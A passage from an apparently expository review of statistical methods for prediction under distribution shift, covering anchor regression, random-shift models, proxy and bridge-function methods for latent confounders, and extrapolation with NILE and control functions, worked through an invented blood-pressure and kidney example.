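For a simple case, let the second covariate have variance 1 and be uncorrelated with the first, and suppose its regression slope in training is 0.5. This slope is β₂ + K₂, and the training data don't separate the two. Some limit on β₂ is necessary, because otherwise the worst-case error would be infinite. Suppose we know that β₂ lies between −1 and 1. If the target adds a variance of u to this covariate, a predictor with a slope of b₂ ≥ 0 has a worst-case error of

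a constant + (b₂ − 0.5)² + u(1 + b₂)².

The second term is the error added by moving away from the least-squares slope, and the third is the error added by the shift if β₂ is −1. Without a shift, the best choice is the least-squares slope of 0.5. The best slope falls to 0.25 at u = 0.2 and is zero from u = 0.5 onwards, where the predictor does not use the covariate. With u = 3, the last two terms add up to 3.25 for a slope of zero and 6.75 for the least-squares slope.

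Even the best predictor's worst-case error grows in proportion to u, so no method can guarantee protection against large shifts in new directions. Anchor regression is particularly vulnerable to these shifts because increasing γ penalises only the between-hospital differences present in the training data. In this example, the second slope stays at 0.5 for every γ. Kostin and colleagues show that if all the shifts are in new directions, the worst-case errors of anchor regression and pooled least squares grow at the same rate.

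They tested this on gene-expression data from the same experiments that Shen and colleagues used. They predicted the expression of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data came from unaltered cells and cells in which one of these three genes had been suppressed. The test data were mixtures that could include cells with a different one of the three suppressed. When the test data contained only the intervention from training, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. When the test data included new interventions, both did worse than least squares. The error of the predictor designed for unseen directions stayed comparatively stable as the shifts became stronger.

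This reverses the ranking from the tests of DRIG, but Shen and colleagues trained on interventions on all ten observed genes, while Kostin and colleagues trained on one intervention at a time. The number of different shifts in the training data may therefore matter more than the choice among these methods.

### Many small random shifts

A worst-case guarantee can be too cautious when nothing pushes the data towards the worst case. Two hospitals may have many small differences in their patients, staff, equipment and record-keeping, with no common direction. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) treats such differences as random.

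The model divides the target population into m small groups of equal probability, where m is large and the groups are defined by covariates and response together. Each group gets a random positive weight W with mean 1, and the reweighted population is a training environment. The weights change both the distribution of the covariates and the distribution of the response given the covariates.

Their main result is a central limit theorem for distributions. For large m, the average of any quantity in the training environment differs from its average in the target by an approximately normal amount with a standard deviation of

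√(Var(W)/m) × the quantity's standard deviation in the target.

The first factor is the same for every quantity. Suppose it is 0.05 and the target resembles hospital A. Mean blood pressure then typically differs by 0.7 mmHg and mean eGFR by 0.6 points. The same rule applies to averages of products, so the covariance between blood pressure and the noise term typically differs by about 8 from its value of −60. K therefore changes, but relative to their natural scale, its changes are about as large as those in blood pressure, which an analyst can see without any kidney tests.

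Jeong and Rothenhäusler use this to weight training environments. If one environment's averages vary around the target's with variance 1 and another's vary independently with variance 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the weighted average has a variance of 0.8. In practice the variances are unknown, so Jeong and Rothenhäusler choose the weights that bring the training averages of many functions of the covariates closest to the target's averages. They then fit the prediction model to the weighted data.

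One test used data from California and Puerto Rico to predict people's incomes in other American states, with weights based on the shares of about 500 occupations. For Texas, adding a little data from Puerto Rico reduced the error of every method. Adding more raised the error under equal weighting and under *importance weighting*, which gives more weight to people whose covariates are typical of the target, but the error stayed low with the new weights. For Washington State, the new method gave Puerto Rico a weight close to zero. Another application used data on gene activity in human tissues, with the brain cortex as the target. The method gave weights of 0.78 to the frontal cortex, 0.17 to the cerebellum and 0.05 or less to each of two fat tissues.

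No variable needs to be exogenous in this model, and hidden causes can shift along with everything else. The model instead assumes that the shifts have no preferred direction. A new prescribing policy that lowers everyone's blood pressure by 20 mmHg would violate this assumption. It would shift one covariate by 1.4 standard deviations, and the model would wrongly imply changes of similar relative size in everything else. Analysts can compare many averages of covariates between environments to see whether the differences look normally distributed and have a common scale. But without target responses they can't check whether the relationship between covariates and response has moved by the same amount.

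In an earlier version of the idea, *Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) allows arbitrary changes in the covariates and adds many small random shocks only to the way the response depends on them. The paper studies cases where the outcome of interest takes a long time to observe, and finds that a method combining long-term and short-term outcomes is robust to the strength of the shift.

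*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) again considers random changes in both parts, this time with a single training environment and a fixed target. It motivates the random-shift model with data from different stores, where the differences between two stores' averages look approximately normal but vary more than sampling error would explain. Under the model, the extra variance should be the same multiple of the sampling variance for every average. Analysts can check for this pattern before they rely on the model.

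## What if the hidden confounder itself changes?

The random-shift models let hidden causes differ between hospitals, but only by many small amounts with no common direction. If people near hospital C eat much more salt than people near hospital A, the change is large and systematic. As in the linear example with U and N, blood pressures alone can't show whether diet or something unrelated to it has changed them. The methods below therefore use an extra measured variable that carries information about diet.

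They assume a *latent shift*. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a change in the distribution of a hidden confounder U while the distribution of everything else given U stays the same. The hospitals then treat the same kinds of patients in different proportions. This is nearly the opposite of the assumption behind instruments, which requires that the hospitals do not differ in diet. Under a latent shift, they may differ in diet, but every other difference between them must result from that one.

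### An example with two diets

Let U = 1 stand for a salty diet, X = 1 for high blood pressure and Y = 1 for impaired kidneys. Nobody measured diet, but patients reported on a questionnaire whether they add salt at the table, with W = 1 for yes. W is a *proxy*, an observed variable that carries information about a hidden confounder. All the numbers are invented.

| | Ordinary diet (U = 0) | Salty diet (U = 1) |
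| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of patients in training | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of patients in the target | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Probability of answering yes (W = 1) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability of high blood pressure (X = 1) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Probability of impaired kidneys if X = 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Of 1,000 training patients, 240 with an ordinary diet and 120 with a salty diet have high blood pressure. Of these, 48 with an ordinary diet and 108 with a salty diet have impaired kidneys, so the risk of impaired kidneys given high blood pressure is 156/360, or 0.43. Of 1,000 target patients, 90 with an ordinary diet and 420 with a salty diet have high blood pressure. Of these, 18 with an ordinary diet and 378 with a salty diet have impaired kidneys, so the risk is 396/510, or 0.78.

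High blood pressure is now more common, at 51% instead of 36%, and it also goes with a higher risk. Importance weighting, the usual correction for a *covariate shift*, handles only the first change. It gives all 360 training patients with high blood pressure the same weight, so their average risk stays at 0.43. Corrections for a *label shift* fail too. They assume that the distribution of the covariates given the response stays the same, but a target patient with impaired kidneys is more likely to have a salty diet than a training patient with impaired kidneys.

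Covariate correction can be free of error even when there is a shift. If blood pressure revealed the diet exactly, the risk at each blood pressure would be the same in both hospitals, and the original predictor would still be right. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues state that the correction is free of error only when there is no shift, which is too strong, and their own simulation design accounts for this.

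### If the proxy's error rates are known

Suppose for now that the analyst knows the probabilities 0.1 and 0.8 with which the two groups answer yes. In the target, 59% of patients answer yes. If a share q of them has a salty diet, then

0.1(1 − q) + 0.8q = 0.59,

which gives q = 0.7. The same equation gives 0.2 for the training data, where 24% answer yes.

We also need the kidney risk in each diet group for the prediction. Among 10,000 training patients, 3,600 have high blood pressure, and 1,200 of those answer yes. If they all had an ordinary diet, we would expect 360 yes answers. Each patient with a salty diet adds 0.7 yes answers on average, so (1,200 − 360)/0.7 = 1,200 of them have a salty diet. Of the 1,560 who also have impaired kidneys, 912 answer yes, and the same calculation gives 1,080 with a salty diet. The kidney risk is therefore 1,080/1,200 = 0.9 with a salty diet and 480/2,400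 = 0.2 with an ordinary one, although we don't know any single patient's diet.

The last step changes the mixture. Among training patients with high blood pressure, two thirds have an ordinary diet and one third a salty one. We multiply each share by how much more common that diet is in the target:

- ordinary diet: 2/3 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.25
- salty diet: 1/3 × 0.7/0.2 = 1.17

Rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.18 and 0.82, so the predicted risk is 0.18 × 0.2 + 0.82 × 0.9 = 0.78.

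Treating the questionnaire answer as if it were the diet gives the wrong risk for the target. Among training patients with high blood pressure, the risk is 0.27 for those who answer no and 0.76 for those who answer yes. Weighting these risks by the target's answers gives 0.60, which is still far too low. The risk given the answer also changes, because a patient with high blood pressure who answers yes has a salty diet with probability 0.80 in training but 0.97 in the target.

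*Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of adjustment to Sander Greenland and Timothy Lash, and points out that the error rates are usually unknown in practice. When they are unknown, we can either work them out from other variables or skip the diet groups altogether.

### Working out the error rates

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use a second extra variable, a *concept* C, and assume that the covariates affect the response only through it. Suppose that high blood pressure harms the kidneys only by damaging small blood vessels, and that doctors record this damage. Then blood pressure, questionnaire answers and kidney health are unrelated among patients with the same vessel damage and the same diet.

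Consider only the patients with vessel damage. To reuse the numbers, suppose that a third of them have a salty diet, that high blood pressure occurs in 0.3 and 0.6 of the two diet groups, and that the kidney risks are 0.2 and 0.9. The first row of a table A contains the number 1 and the share who answer yes. Its second row contains the share with high blood pressure and the share with both. Table B has the same entries but counts only patients with impaired kidneys:

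| | A, column 1 | A, column 2 | B, column 1 | B, column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.253 |
| Row 2 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.148 |

Both tables are sums over the two diet groups, and B differs from A only in multiplying each group's term by that group's kidney risk. The eigenvalues of A⁻¹B are therefore the kidney risks. Here the matrix has rows (0.1, −0.08) and (1, 1), and its eigenvalues are 0.2 and 0.9. The matching row eigenvectors, scaled to start with 1, are (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.8), and their second entries are the error rates. This calculation recovers the kidney risks and error rates without observing anyone's diet.

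This doesn't tell us which group eats the salt, but the prediction sums over both groups, so their labels don't matter. With the error rates, the analyst can compute everything else from the training data as before, and needs only blood pressures from the target. High blood pressure occurs in 0.3 + 0.3q of patients, so a share of 0.51 again gives q = 0.7. The covariates of the whole target sample thus replace the missing questionnaire.

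The calculation requires a discrete U with no more values than X or W, and every value of U in the target must also occur in training. The matrices must have inverses, and the kidney risk must differ between the groups at a given level of vessel damage. The calculation also fails if blood pressure affects the kidneys by any other route. For data with many variables, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues replace the tables with a neural network that learns a hidden categorical variable and is constrained to follow the same causal graph.

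Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, do not use a concept. They assume instead that each value of the confounder has probability at least η for some covariate values, where η is above one half. If η is 1, some covariate values occur only with a salty diet and others only with an ordinary one. With a detailed medical record as X, the proportion answering yes would then range from 0.1 to 0.8 across records, and the two extremes give the error rates. For smaller η, the error in the estimated diet probabilities is at most of the order of (1 − η)/(2η − 1).

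Our binary example violates this condition, because only a third of patients with high blood pressure have a salty diet. The proportion answering yes is 0.33 among patients with high blood pressure and 0.19 among those with normal blood pressure. A model that uses these two groups of patients as its hidden groups fits the data perfectly. It also satisfies every condition with η = 1, so the training data can't rule it out, yet its prediction for the target stays at 0.43.

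Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 as the number of covariates grows, provided that each new covariate adds enough information about the confounder. That is plausible for rich data, but a flexible predictor needs little adaptation once the covariates reveal the confounder for almost everyone. The method helps most when the covariates clearly identify the diet of some patients but leave it uncertain for many others.

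Their algorithm has two training stages:

1. One network turns the covariates into probabilities for each value of the confounder, and a table of error rates turns these into a prediction of the proxy.
2. A second network learns a separate predictor, or "expert", for each value of the confounder. The experts share all layers but the last, and the probabilities from the first stage determine how much each one counts.

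At prediction time, the method estimates the new shares of the confounder from a batch of target covariates and reweights the experts without retraining. Prashant and colleagues say that the method needs no target covariates during training, but it does need them before it can adapt.

Several tables of error rates can fit the proxy equally well, so the first stage chooses among them by adding a penalty equal to the largest variance of any row. According to a theorem in the paper, when η is 1, the true table has a strictly smaller penalty than any other table that fits. The theorem is false even with two groups. If the true rates are 0.1 and 0.8, the penalty depends only on 0.1, because it is further from one half. Replacing 0.8 with 0.85 and adjusting the diet probabilities gives another table that fits equally well and has the same penalty.

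The method can also work without a proxy if there are several training datasets and the confounder's distribution differs between them. The dataset label then replaces the proxy in the first stage, and only one dataset needs to include responses.

### Bridge functions

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid estimating the diet groups at all. They look for a *bridge function*, a function of the proxy whose average in each confounder group equals the average response in that group. For patients with high blood pressure, the function

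h(W) = 0.1 + W

does this. Its average is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 with an ordinary diet and 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 with a salty one. The value for a patient who answers yes is 1.1, which is no probability, but only the averages have to make sense.

Because h is right in each group, it is right for every mixture of the groups. Among patients with high blood pressure, 33% answer yes in training and 68% do in the target, so the average of h rises from 0.43 to 0.78.

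We can find h from two training environments. Suppose a second hospital has the same number of patients on each diet. Among its patients with high blood pressure, 57% answer yes and 67% have impaired kidneys. The line through the points (0.33, 0.43) and (0.57, 0.67) has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.1, which gives h. This applies the two-hospital instrument formula from the beginning to patients with the same blood pressure, with the proxy in place of the covariate. Here the hospitals must differ in diet, because otherwise the two points would coincide.

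One hospital provides only one point, and infinitely many lines pass through it. The line 0.27 + 0.49W, which led to the wrong prediction of 0.60, is one of them. Tsai and colleagues make the same argument in matrix form. With a single environment, the probability of the response given the proxy and the covariates solves the bridge equation, but that probability changes when the confounder's distribution changes.

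A concept can replace the second hospital. Among patients with the same vessel damage, those with high blood pressure more often eat a salty diet, so differences in blood pressure provide the second point. Unlike the eigenvalue method, this version needs target data on the concept and the proxy as well as the covariates.

The general conditions resemble those of the eigenvalue method, but U no longer has to be discrete if there is a concept. *Positivity* means that every value of U in the target also occurs in training. *Completeness* means that, for a given concept, only the zero function of U averages to zero at every covariate value. In the binary case, completeness only requires the share of salty diets to vary with blood pressure. A bridge must also exist, which it generally won't if the proxy has fewer values than U.

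With several environments instead of a concept, there must be at least as many environments as values of U, and their mixtures must be sufficiently different, which is a problem when U is continuous. Tsai and colleagues construct an example where U is an angle and its density in environment r is proportional to 1 + cos(ru). After k training environments, a bridge whose error at angle u is cos((k + 1)u) has an average error of zero in each of them, but 0.5 in the next environment. More environments help only if such rapidly varying errors are implausible.

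Tsai and colleagues estimate the bridge with two kernel regressions, which can fit smooth nonlinear functions. The first predicts the proxy from the covariates and the concept or environment label, and the second predicts the response from the fitted proxy values, as in two-stage least squares. A third regression, fitted in the target, estimates how the proxy depends on the covariates there. Predictions for new target patients then require only their covariates.

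Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues use the same bridge to estimate the effect of an intervention in the target, such as the share of patients who would have impaired kidneys if everyone had high blood pressure. We average h over all target patients instead of only those with high blood pressure, because an intervention doesn't select patients by diet. Since 59% of them answer yes, the share is 0.1 + 0.59 = 0.69. The prediction of 0.78 is higher because patients who have high blood pressure without an intervention more often eat a lot of salt. Averaging over all patients requires only the questionnaires from the target, so we can estimate the causal effect without target covariates.

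In matrix form, their result is

q(y | do(x)) = P(y | E, x) P(W | E, x)⁺ Q(W).

The first matrix contains the probability of response y in each training environment E, the second contains the proxy's distribution in each of those environments, and Q(W) is the proxy's distribution in the target. The superscript + denotes a generalised inverse. The product of the first two factors is the bridge. The rank of P(W | E, x) must be at least the number of values U can take, which analysts can check from the data if they know that number.

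| Method | Training data | Target data | What makes the answer unique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | X, C, W and Y from one environment | X | The concept carries the whole effect of X on Y |
| Prashant and colleagues | X, W and Y from one environment, or X from several and Y from one of them | X, at prediction time | Some covariate values make each value of U almost certain |
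| Tsai and colleagues, with concepts | X, C, W and Y from one environment | X, C and W | X varies with U among people with the same C |
| Tsai and colleagues, without concepts | X, W and Y from several environments | X and W | At least as many different environments as values of U |
| Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues, for causal effects | X, W and Y from several environments | W | The same as in the row above |

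### How well do these methods adapt?

Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which the assumptions hold. The next table uses AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All four tests use a binary confounder and essentially the same simulated system. The first is from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, and the other three, which don't use concepts, are from Tsai and colleagues.

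| Share of one confounder group in training | Its share in the target | No adaptation | Adapted | Trained on target responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

In the first test, weighting the training data to match the target's covariates reduced the AUROC to 0.33, so the model ranked most pairs in the wrong order. Weighting by the true label frequencies left it at 0.68. A neural network without the causal graph's structure reached only 0.67, which suggests that the assumptions about concept and proxy produced the gain. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used the true confounder in their formula, it reached 0.92, so the loss comes from estimating the groups. They also found the network difficult to tune.

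Tsai and colleagues later repeated this kind of test with a method that uses bridge functions and a concept. Its AUROC stayed nearly constant as the share of the confounder group rose from 0.1 to 0.9. The method used the target's proxies and concepts, which the earlier eigenvalue method does not use. Adding the target's proxies to the eigenvalue method did not improve its performance, so the extra data alone don't explain the difference.

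They also tried two training environments with a continuous confounder. The predictions were still good, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. But the average response was (2U − 1)X and the average proxy was 2U − 1, so the simple bridge W × X is exact at every value of U, which makes this an easier test than a less regular relationship would be.

Tsai and colleagues' test on chest X-rays is more realistic, but only the version with concepts worked well. The task was to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding. They resampled the data to change the association between findings and patients' sex, and used age as the proxy. The concept was a numerical summary of the radiologist's written report. But the labels came from the same reports, and the method used reports from the target environment. A hospital with those reports could extract the labels directly, so this result is weak evidence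 that the method works when labels are really missing. Without concepts, the method recovered much less of the lost performance and didn't beat a kernel model trained only on the original environments. Tsai and colleagues suggest that two environments with 250 training examples each may have been too few or too similar.

Prashant and colleagues report the largest gains. They simulated three confounder groups whose shares changed from 15%, 35% and 50% to 70%, 20% and 10%. Ordinary training had an accuracy of 0.48, and their method reached 0.90, or 0.87 without the penalty. When several datasets replaced the proxy, accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.81.

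On American census data the gains were smaller. The researchers hid a variable such as disability or state of residence and changed its distribution drastically. In three of the five tasks, the smaller group's share went from 5% to 95%. Accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.66 for predicting long commutes, from 0.81 to 0.88 for income, from 0.78 to 0.81 for public health insurance and from 0.67 to 0.71 for employment. For predicting whether people had moved house, it rose from 0.755 to 0.758, which was less than the variation between runs. The proxies for commuting and insurance were synthetic, so only the employment task tested a proxy that the census had recorded.

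The comparison with the bridge method in these tests isn't informative, because that method needs a proxy and either a concept or several environments, and Prashant and colleagues gave it random noise in place of whatever was missing. Their measurements of running time and memory use are more useful. The bridge method's running time grows with the cube of the sample size, which makes it impractical for very large datasets, while their own method's memory use stays constant.

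Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues compared two estimators of causal effects in simulations with two training environments and 20,000 observations. One fits all the probabilities in the causal model by maximum likelihood and had an average absolute error of 0.040. The other inserts observed frequencies into the formula and had an error of 0.058, but it is faster and comes with confidence intervals. With a third environment and 25,000 observations, both errors fell to about 0.025.

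Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues also tested their method on real data for which an experiment provides the answer. The travel site Expedia had ranked hotels by its usual algorithm in some searches and at random in others. They used the algorithm-ranked searches to estimate how likely users are to click on a hotel placed at the top, with price as the proxy, and checked the estimates against the random rankings. They trained on 25 hotels and tested on 18. The average error was 0.044, compared with 0.051 when they used the uncorrected click rate of top-ranked training hotels. The improvement is modest, and the assumptions are doubtful here because the algorithm may use price to rank hotels. If it does, the proxy directly affects a hotel's position, which their model rules out.

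### Poor proxies, other shifts and new groups

A proxy is useless if both groups answer yes at the same rate. If 10% of patients answer yes whatever their diet, 10% of patients in the target will answer yes whatever the value of q. A weak proxy makes the estimate of q imprecise. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, an error of one percentage point in the target's proportion of yes answers changes the estimate by ten points, compared with 1.4 points for rates of 0.1 and 0.8. With 1,000 questionnaires, the standard error of q would be 0.16 for the weaker proxy and 0.02 for the stronger one. In the noisiest simulation of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, the eigenvalue method for continuous data did worse than no adaptation.

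With more than two groups, even an informative proxy may not be enough to determine the causal probability. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues give an example with three groups in which the proxy's distribution in the first group is a mixture of its distributions in the other two. Group shares of 60%, 30% and 10% then produce the same overall proxy distribution as shares of 50%, 33% and 17%. The causal probability is 0.39 in one case and 0.367 in the other, and we can't tell from the proxy data which is correct, however large the sample.

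The two families of methods also respond differently to changes other than a latent shift. Suppose hospital C prescribes more drugs, so that 20% and 50% of the two diet groups have high blood pressure instead of 30% and 60%. Only 41% of all its patients then have high blood pressure, so methods that infer the diets from blood pressures estimate q as 0.37 and predict a risk of 0.58 given high blood pressure. The bridge still gives the true risk, 0.80, because it takes the diets of patients with high blood pressure from their questionnaires. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues prove that their formula also holds when the environment affects the covariate directly.

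Now suppose the prescriptions are unchanged but hospital C words its questionnaire differently, and only 60% of patients with a salty diet answer yes. The bridge's prediction falls to 0.61, although the true risk is 0.78. The methods that use only blood pressures from the target still predict 0.78. An analyst with both kinds of data can compute both predictions, and if they clearly disagree, at least one assumption is wrong. Both families of methods fail if doctors tell patients with high blood pressure to avoid salt and those patients underreport how much they eat, because the proxy's errors then depend on the covariate.

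None of the methods can handle a value of U that never occurred in training. Suppose that 40% of target patients have the familiar salty diet and another 30% belong to a new group. The new group has the same rates of high blood pressure and of answering yes as the salty-diet patients, but a kidney risk of only 0.1 when their blood pressure is high. The unlabelled target data look the same as before, so every method still predicts 0.78, while the true risk is 0.49. If the new group had been present but rare in training, its risk would be identified in principle. But if it made up 0.1% of training patients and 30% of target patients, each of its training patients would get a weight of 300, and the estimate would depend on a handful of people.

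## When can a model predict outside the range of its training data?

The kidney example has so far assumed a straight line, so a model can calculate eGFR at a blood pressure of 200 from its averages at 130 and 140. Real relationships may be curved, and a model can learn a relationship from training data only on the covariate's *support*, the set of values it takes in the training distribution. If readings are normally distributed, a few hundred patients from hospital A will include almost nobody above 180, but about 8% of hospital C's patients are above it.

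Suppose the causal function is 98 − 0.2x everywhere. A second function is the same up to 180 and then falls by 1 point per mmHg, because very high pressure damages the kidneys faster. Both give 62 at a pressure of 180. At 200, the first gives 58 and the second 42. If no training patient is above 180, we can't tell which function is right from any amount of training data, even with a perfect instrument. Blood pressures from hospital C don't help either, because they show that some patients are above 180 but not how pressure affects their kidneys.

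Linear models hide this problem because they assume that the relationship stays linear outside the support. The causal line through the averages of hospitals A and B predicts 66 at a pressure of 160. This prediction is 3 × 70 − 2 × 72, so it gives hospital A's average a weight of 3 and hospital B's a weight of −2. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) penalises such negative weights. In a simulation with ten training units and a target outside their range, the weakest penalty gave the smallest error when the true function was linear. According to the paper, a little extrapolation should help when the function is quadratic, but a lot should do harm.

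Other models make different assumptions about what happens outside the training range. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) compares several models on data from a cubic function. Random forests predict a constant beyond the training range, while neural networks fit almost perfectly inside it and behave arbitrarily outside. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) points out that software may need to flag predictions outside the support of the training data when a method such as linear regression extrapolates by default. According to the paper, there seems to be no general strategy for missing support, but it suggests asking a less ambitious question that can be answered with the data, such as what happens after one period instead of four.

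### When is the causal function the safest choice?

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) separates the support problem from the problem of hidden confounding. In its model, the response is f(X) + ε, where the causal function f may be nonlinear. The covariates X are g(A) plus a term that contains the hidden confounders, where A is an exogenous variable such as the dose of a drug. Interventions on X or A create new environments, and the aim is to minimise the worst error over a given set of interventions.

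An intervention is *confounding-removing* if it makes the covariates independent of the hidden confounders, as random assignment does. If the set of interventions contains such an intervention, the causal function f has the smallest worst-case error. Its error is σ² in every environment. Under the confounding-removing intervention, any other function f′ has an error of σ² plus the average of (f − f′)², so its worst case is at least as bad. This argument doesn't require f to be linear.

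Without such an intervention, another function may do better than the causal function, but the difference between them is limited. Christiansen and colleagues show that if the other function's worst-case error is no higher than the causal function's, the average squared difference between the two is at most 4σ² in every environment in the set. In the kidney example, this loose limit allows a typical difference of 20 points of eGFR.

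*Confounding-preserving* interventions leave the hidden-confounder term unchanged and may then transform the covariates, provided the analyst knows the transformation. For example, an intervention could add 20 mmHg to every patient's blood pressure, or halve its distance from 120 mmHg. Halving the distance also halves K, so this condition allows more interventions than requiring K to stay constant.

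If the target covariates stay inside the training support, knowing f on that support is enough for either type of set. Christiansen and colleagues also prove three impossibility results that show what goes wrong otherwise.

If interventions are unrestricted, the training data may not determine the best predictor. Suppose a hidden variable H with standard deviation s adds H/s to both the covariate X and the response, and the causal effect of X on the response is β. The training data look the same for every value of s. If an intervention then sets X equal to H, the hidden variable adds X/s to the response, so the best slope is β + 1/s. Depending on s, this could be any number above β.

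The second result is that if f can be any continuous function, then for every predictor some causal function fits the training distribution equally well but makes the predictor's worst-case error exceed the best possible one by any chosen amount. This holds even when the analyst knows f exactly on the support of the training data.

The third result applies even if f is a straight line. Suppose that doctors in the target give a higher dose than any in training, and that the effect of the dose on blood pressure can be any continuous function. The analyst then doesn't know how much the higher dose changes blood pressure, and so can't tell how strongly to guard against the shift. Blood pressures from the target would show the size of the change, which would solve this problem but not the second.

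Limiting how steep the function can be gives an approximate guarantee. If neither f nor the predictor changes by more than L per unit, and they agree on the support, they can differ by at most 2Lδ at a distance δ beyond it. With L = 0.5 points of eGFR per mmHg, the bound is 5 points at 5 mmHg and 20 points at 20 mmHg. A 20-point difference could add 400 to a squared error that is otherwise 100, so the guarantee is useful only close to the training data.

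### NILE: a curve that continues as a straight line

A model can predict exactly outside the support of its training data only if the values of f on the support determine its values everywhere else. This holds if f is known to be a polynomial of a fixed degree, or a smooth curve that continues as a straight line beyond each edge of the support. Christiansen and colleagues make the second assumption in NILE, the "Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator".

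NILE represents f inside the training range as a weighted sum of spline functions, which are smooth curves made of cubic pieces. The weights are unknown, so 50 spline functions require at least 50 instruments. NILE creates them from a single instrument by transforming it with another set of splines. This wouldn't work if the instrument were a label distinguishing two hospitals, because every function of a two-valued variable is a linear function of it.

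The method then minimises the objective of a K-class estimator, with λ as the weight on the two-stage least-squares loss, plus a penalty on curvature. As in PULSE, a test on the training data determines λ. Outside the training range, the curve continues with the slope it has at the edge. This slope matters most for extrapolation, but it is among the hardest to estimate because the data are usually thinnest near the edge. If the slope is wrong by 0.1 points per mmHg, the prediction is wrong by 2 points at 20 mmHg beyond the edge.

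Christiansen and colleagues tested NILE on simulated samples of 200 observations from 100 different models. A nonparametric instrumental-variable method predicted slightly better than NILE inside the training range but much worse under strong interventions that went beyond it. Least squares with the same straight-line continuation matched NILE when there was no confounding but did worse when there was. The average λ rose from 0.015 without confounding to 5.1 in the most confounded setting, as intended. However, the true functions came from a class of splines that continue as straight lines, so NILE's main assumption was true by design. When the instrument had no effect on the covariate, NILE reduced to least squares, which avoids the erratic estimates that weak instruments produce but does not correct for confounding.

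NILE also had the lowest error among several nonlinear methods on a benchmark where all test points lay inside the support, even with half the data. It is therefore a competitive estimator of f within the training range, but the benchmark did not test the straight continuation outside it.

### Control functions

NILE compares whole environments or instrument values with each other. A *control function* instead estimates the endogenous part of the noise for each patient and includes it in the regression. Let Z be the instrument and let V be the part of the covariate that Z doesn't explain, so for hospitals V is a patient's distance from the hospital's mean. If Z is independent of V and ε, then

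average response given X and V = f(X) + c(V),

where c(V), the control function, is the average noise among patients with that V. In the linear kidney example this is 98 − 0.2X − 0.3V, the same regression that generative invariance fits.

The advantage is that f no longer has to be linear. At a blood pressure of 135, the expected eGFR is 72.5 in hospital A, where V is −5, and 69.5 in hospital B, where V is +5. The causal effect of a pressure of 135 is the same in both, so the difference of 3 points must come from V. If c is linear, its slope is −3/10 = −0.3. The control function is then 1.5 in hospital A, and subtracting it from that hospital's average gives f(135) = 72.5 − 1.5 = 71. We can repeat the last step at every pressure to trace a curved f from only two hospitals.

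This requires more than two-stage least squares does. In the earlier case, hospital B's patients would have the same mean pressure without treatment as hospital A's, 140, but hospital B's doctors halve each patient's distance from 120, which lowers the mean to 130. Two-stage least squares still finds −0.2. But a patient in hospital B with a pressure of 135, where V is +5, would have had a pressure of 150 without treatment, which is 10 mmHg above average. The expected eGFR at 135 in hospital B is therefore 68 instead of 69.5. Comparing the two hospitals then gives a slope of −0.45 for c and a value of 70.25 for f, although the true value of f is 71.

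The comparison also requires that the same blood pressure occurs in both hospitals. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the two hospitals' values of X don't overlap. Let Z be −1 in one hospital and 1 in the other, X = Z + V and Y = V + U, where V and U are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. X has no causal effect on Y. All negative values of X come from the first hospital and all positive ones from the second, so V can be calculated exactly from X. A predictor that uses V has a mean squared error of 1/3 in both hospitals, compared with 2/3 for the causal function. Its residuals also have the same distribution in both, so it passes any test of invariance on the training data. In a third hospital with Z = 3, X lies between 2 and 4. If the predictor stays constant beyond 2, its error there rises to 5/3.

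### Boosted control functions

A hospital that meets a new patient often can't compute V, because the patient doesn't come with a training hospital's mean. One could drop c(V) and predict with f alone, but this throws away information. Gnecco and colleagues keep the part of c(V) that one can predict from combinations of covariates that Z doesn't move. They call the result the *boosted control function*:

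f(x) + average of c(V) given those combinations.

The prediction f(X) + c(V) can be identified even when the causal function f can't. In one example, Z moves two covariates equally, with X₁ = Z + V₁ and X₂ = Z + V₂. The true functions are f(X) = X₁ and c(V) = V₁. But X₁ + V₁ equals 2X₁ − X₂ + V₂, so f(X) = 2X₁ − X₂ and c(V) = V₂ fit the data just as well.

The difference X₁ − X₂ equals V₁ − V₂ and doesn't depend on Z. If V₁ and V₂ are independent with the same normal distribution, the average of V₁ given this difference is half the difference. The boosted control function is therefore X₁ + 0.5(X₁ − X₂). Starting from the other causal function gives 2X₁ − X₂ − 0.5(X₁ − X₂), which is the same function. The table shows mean squared errors when Z, V₁, V₂ and the unpredictable part of the response all have variance 1.

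| Predictor | Formula | Error in training | Error if Z is 3 units higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
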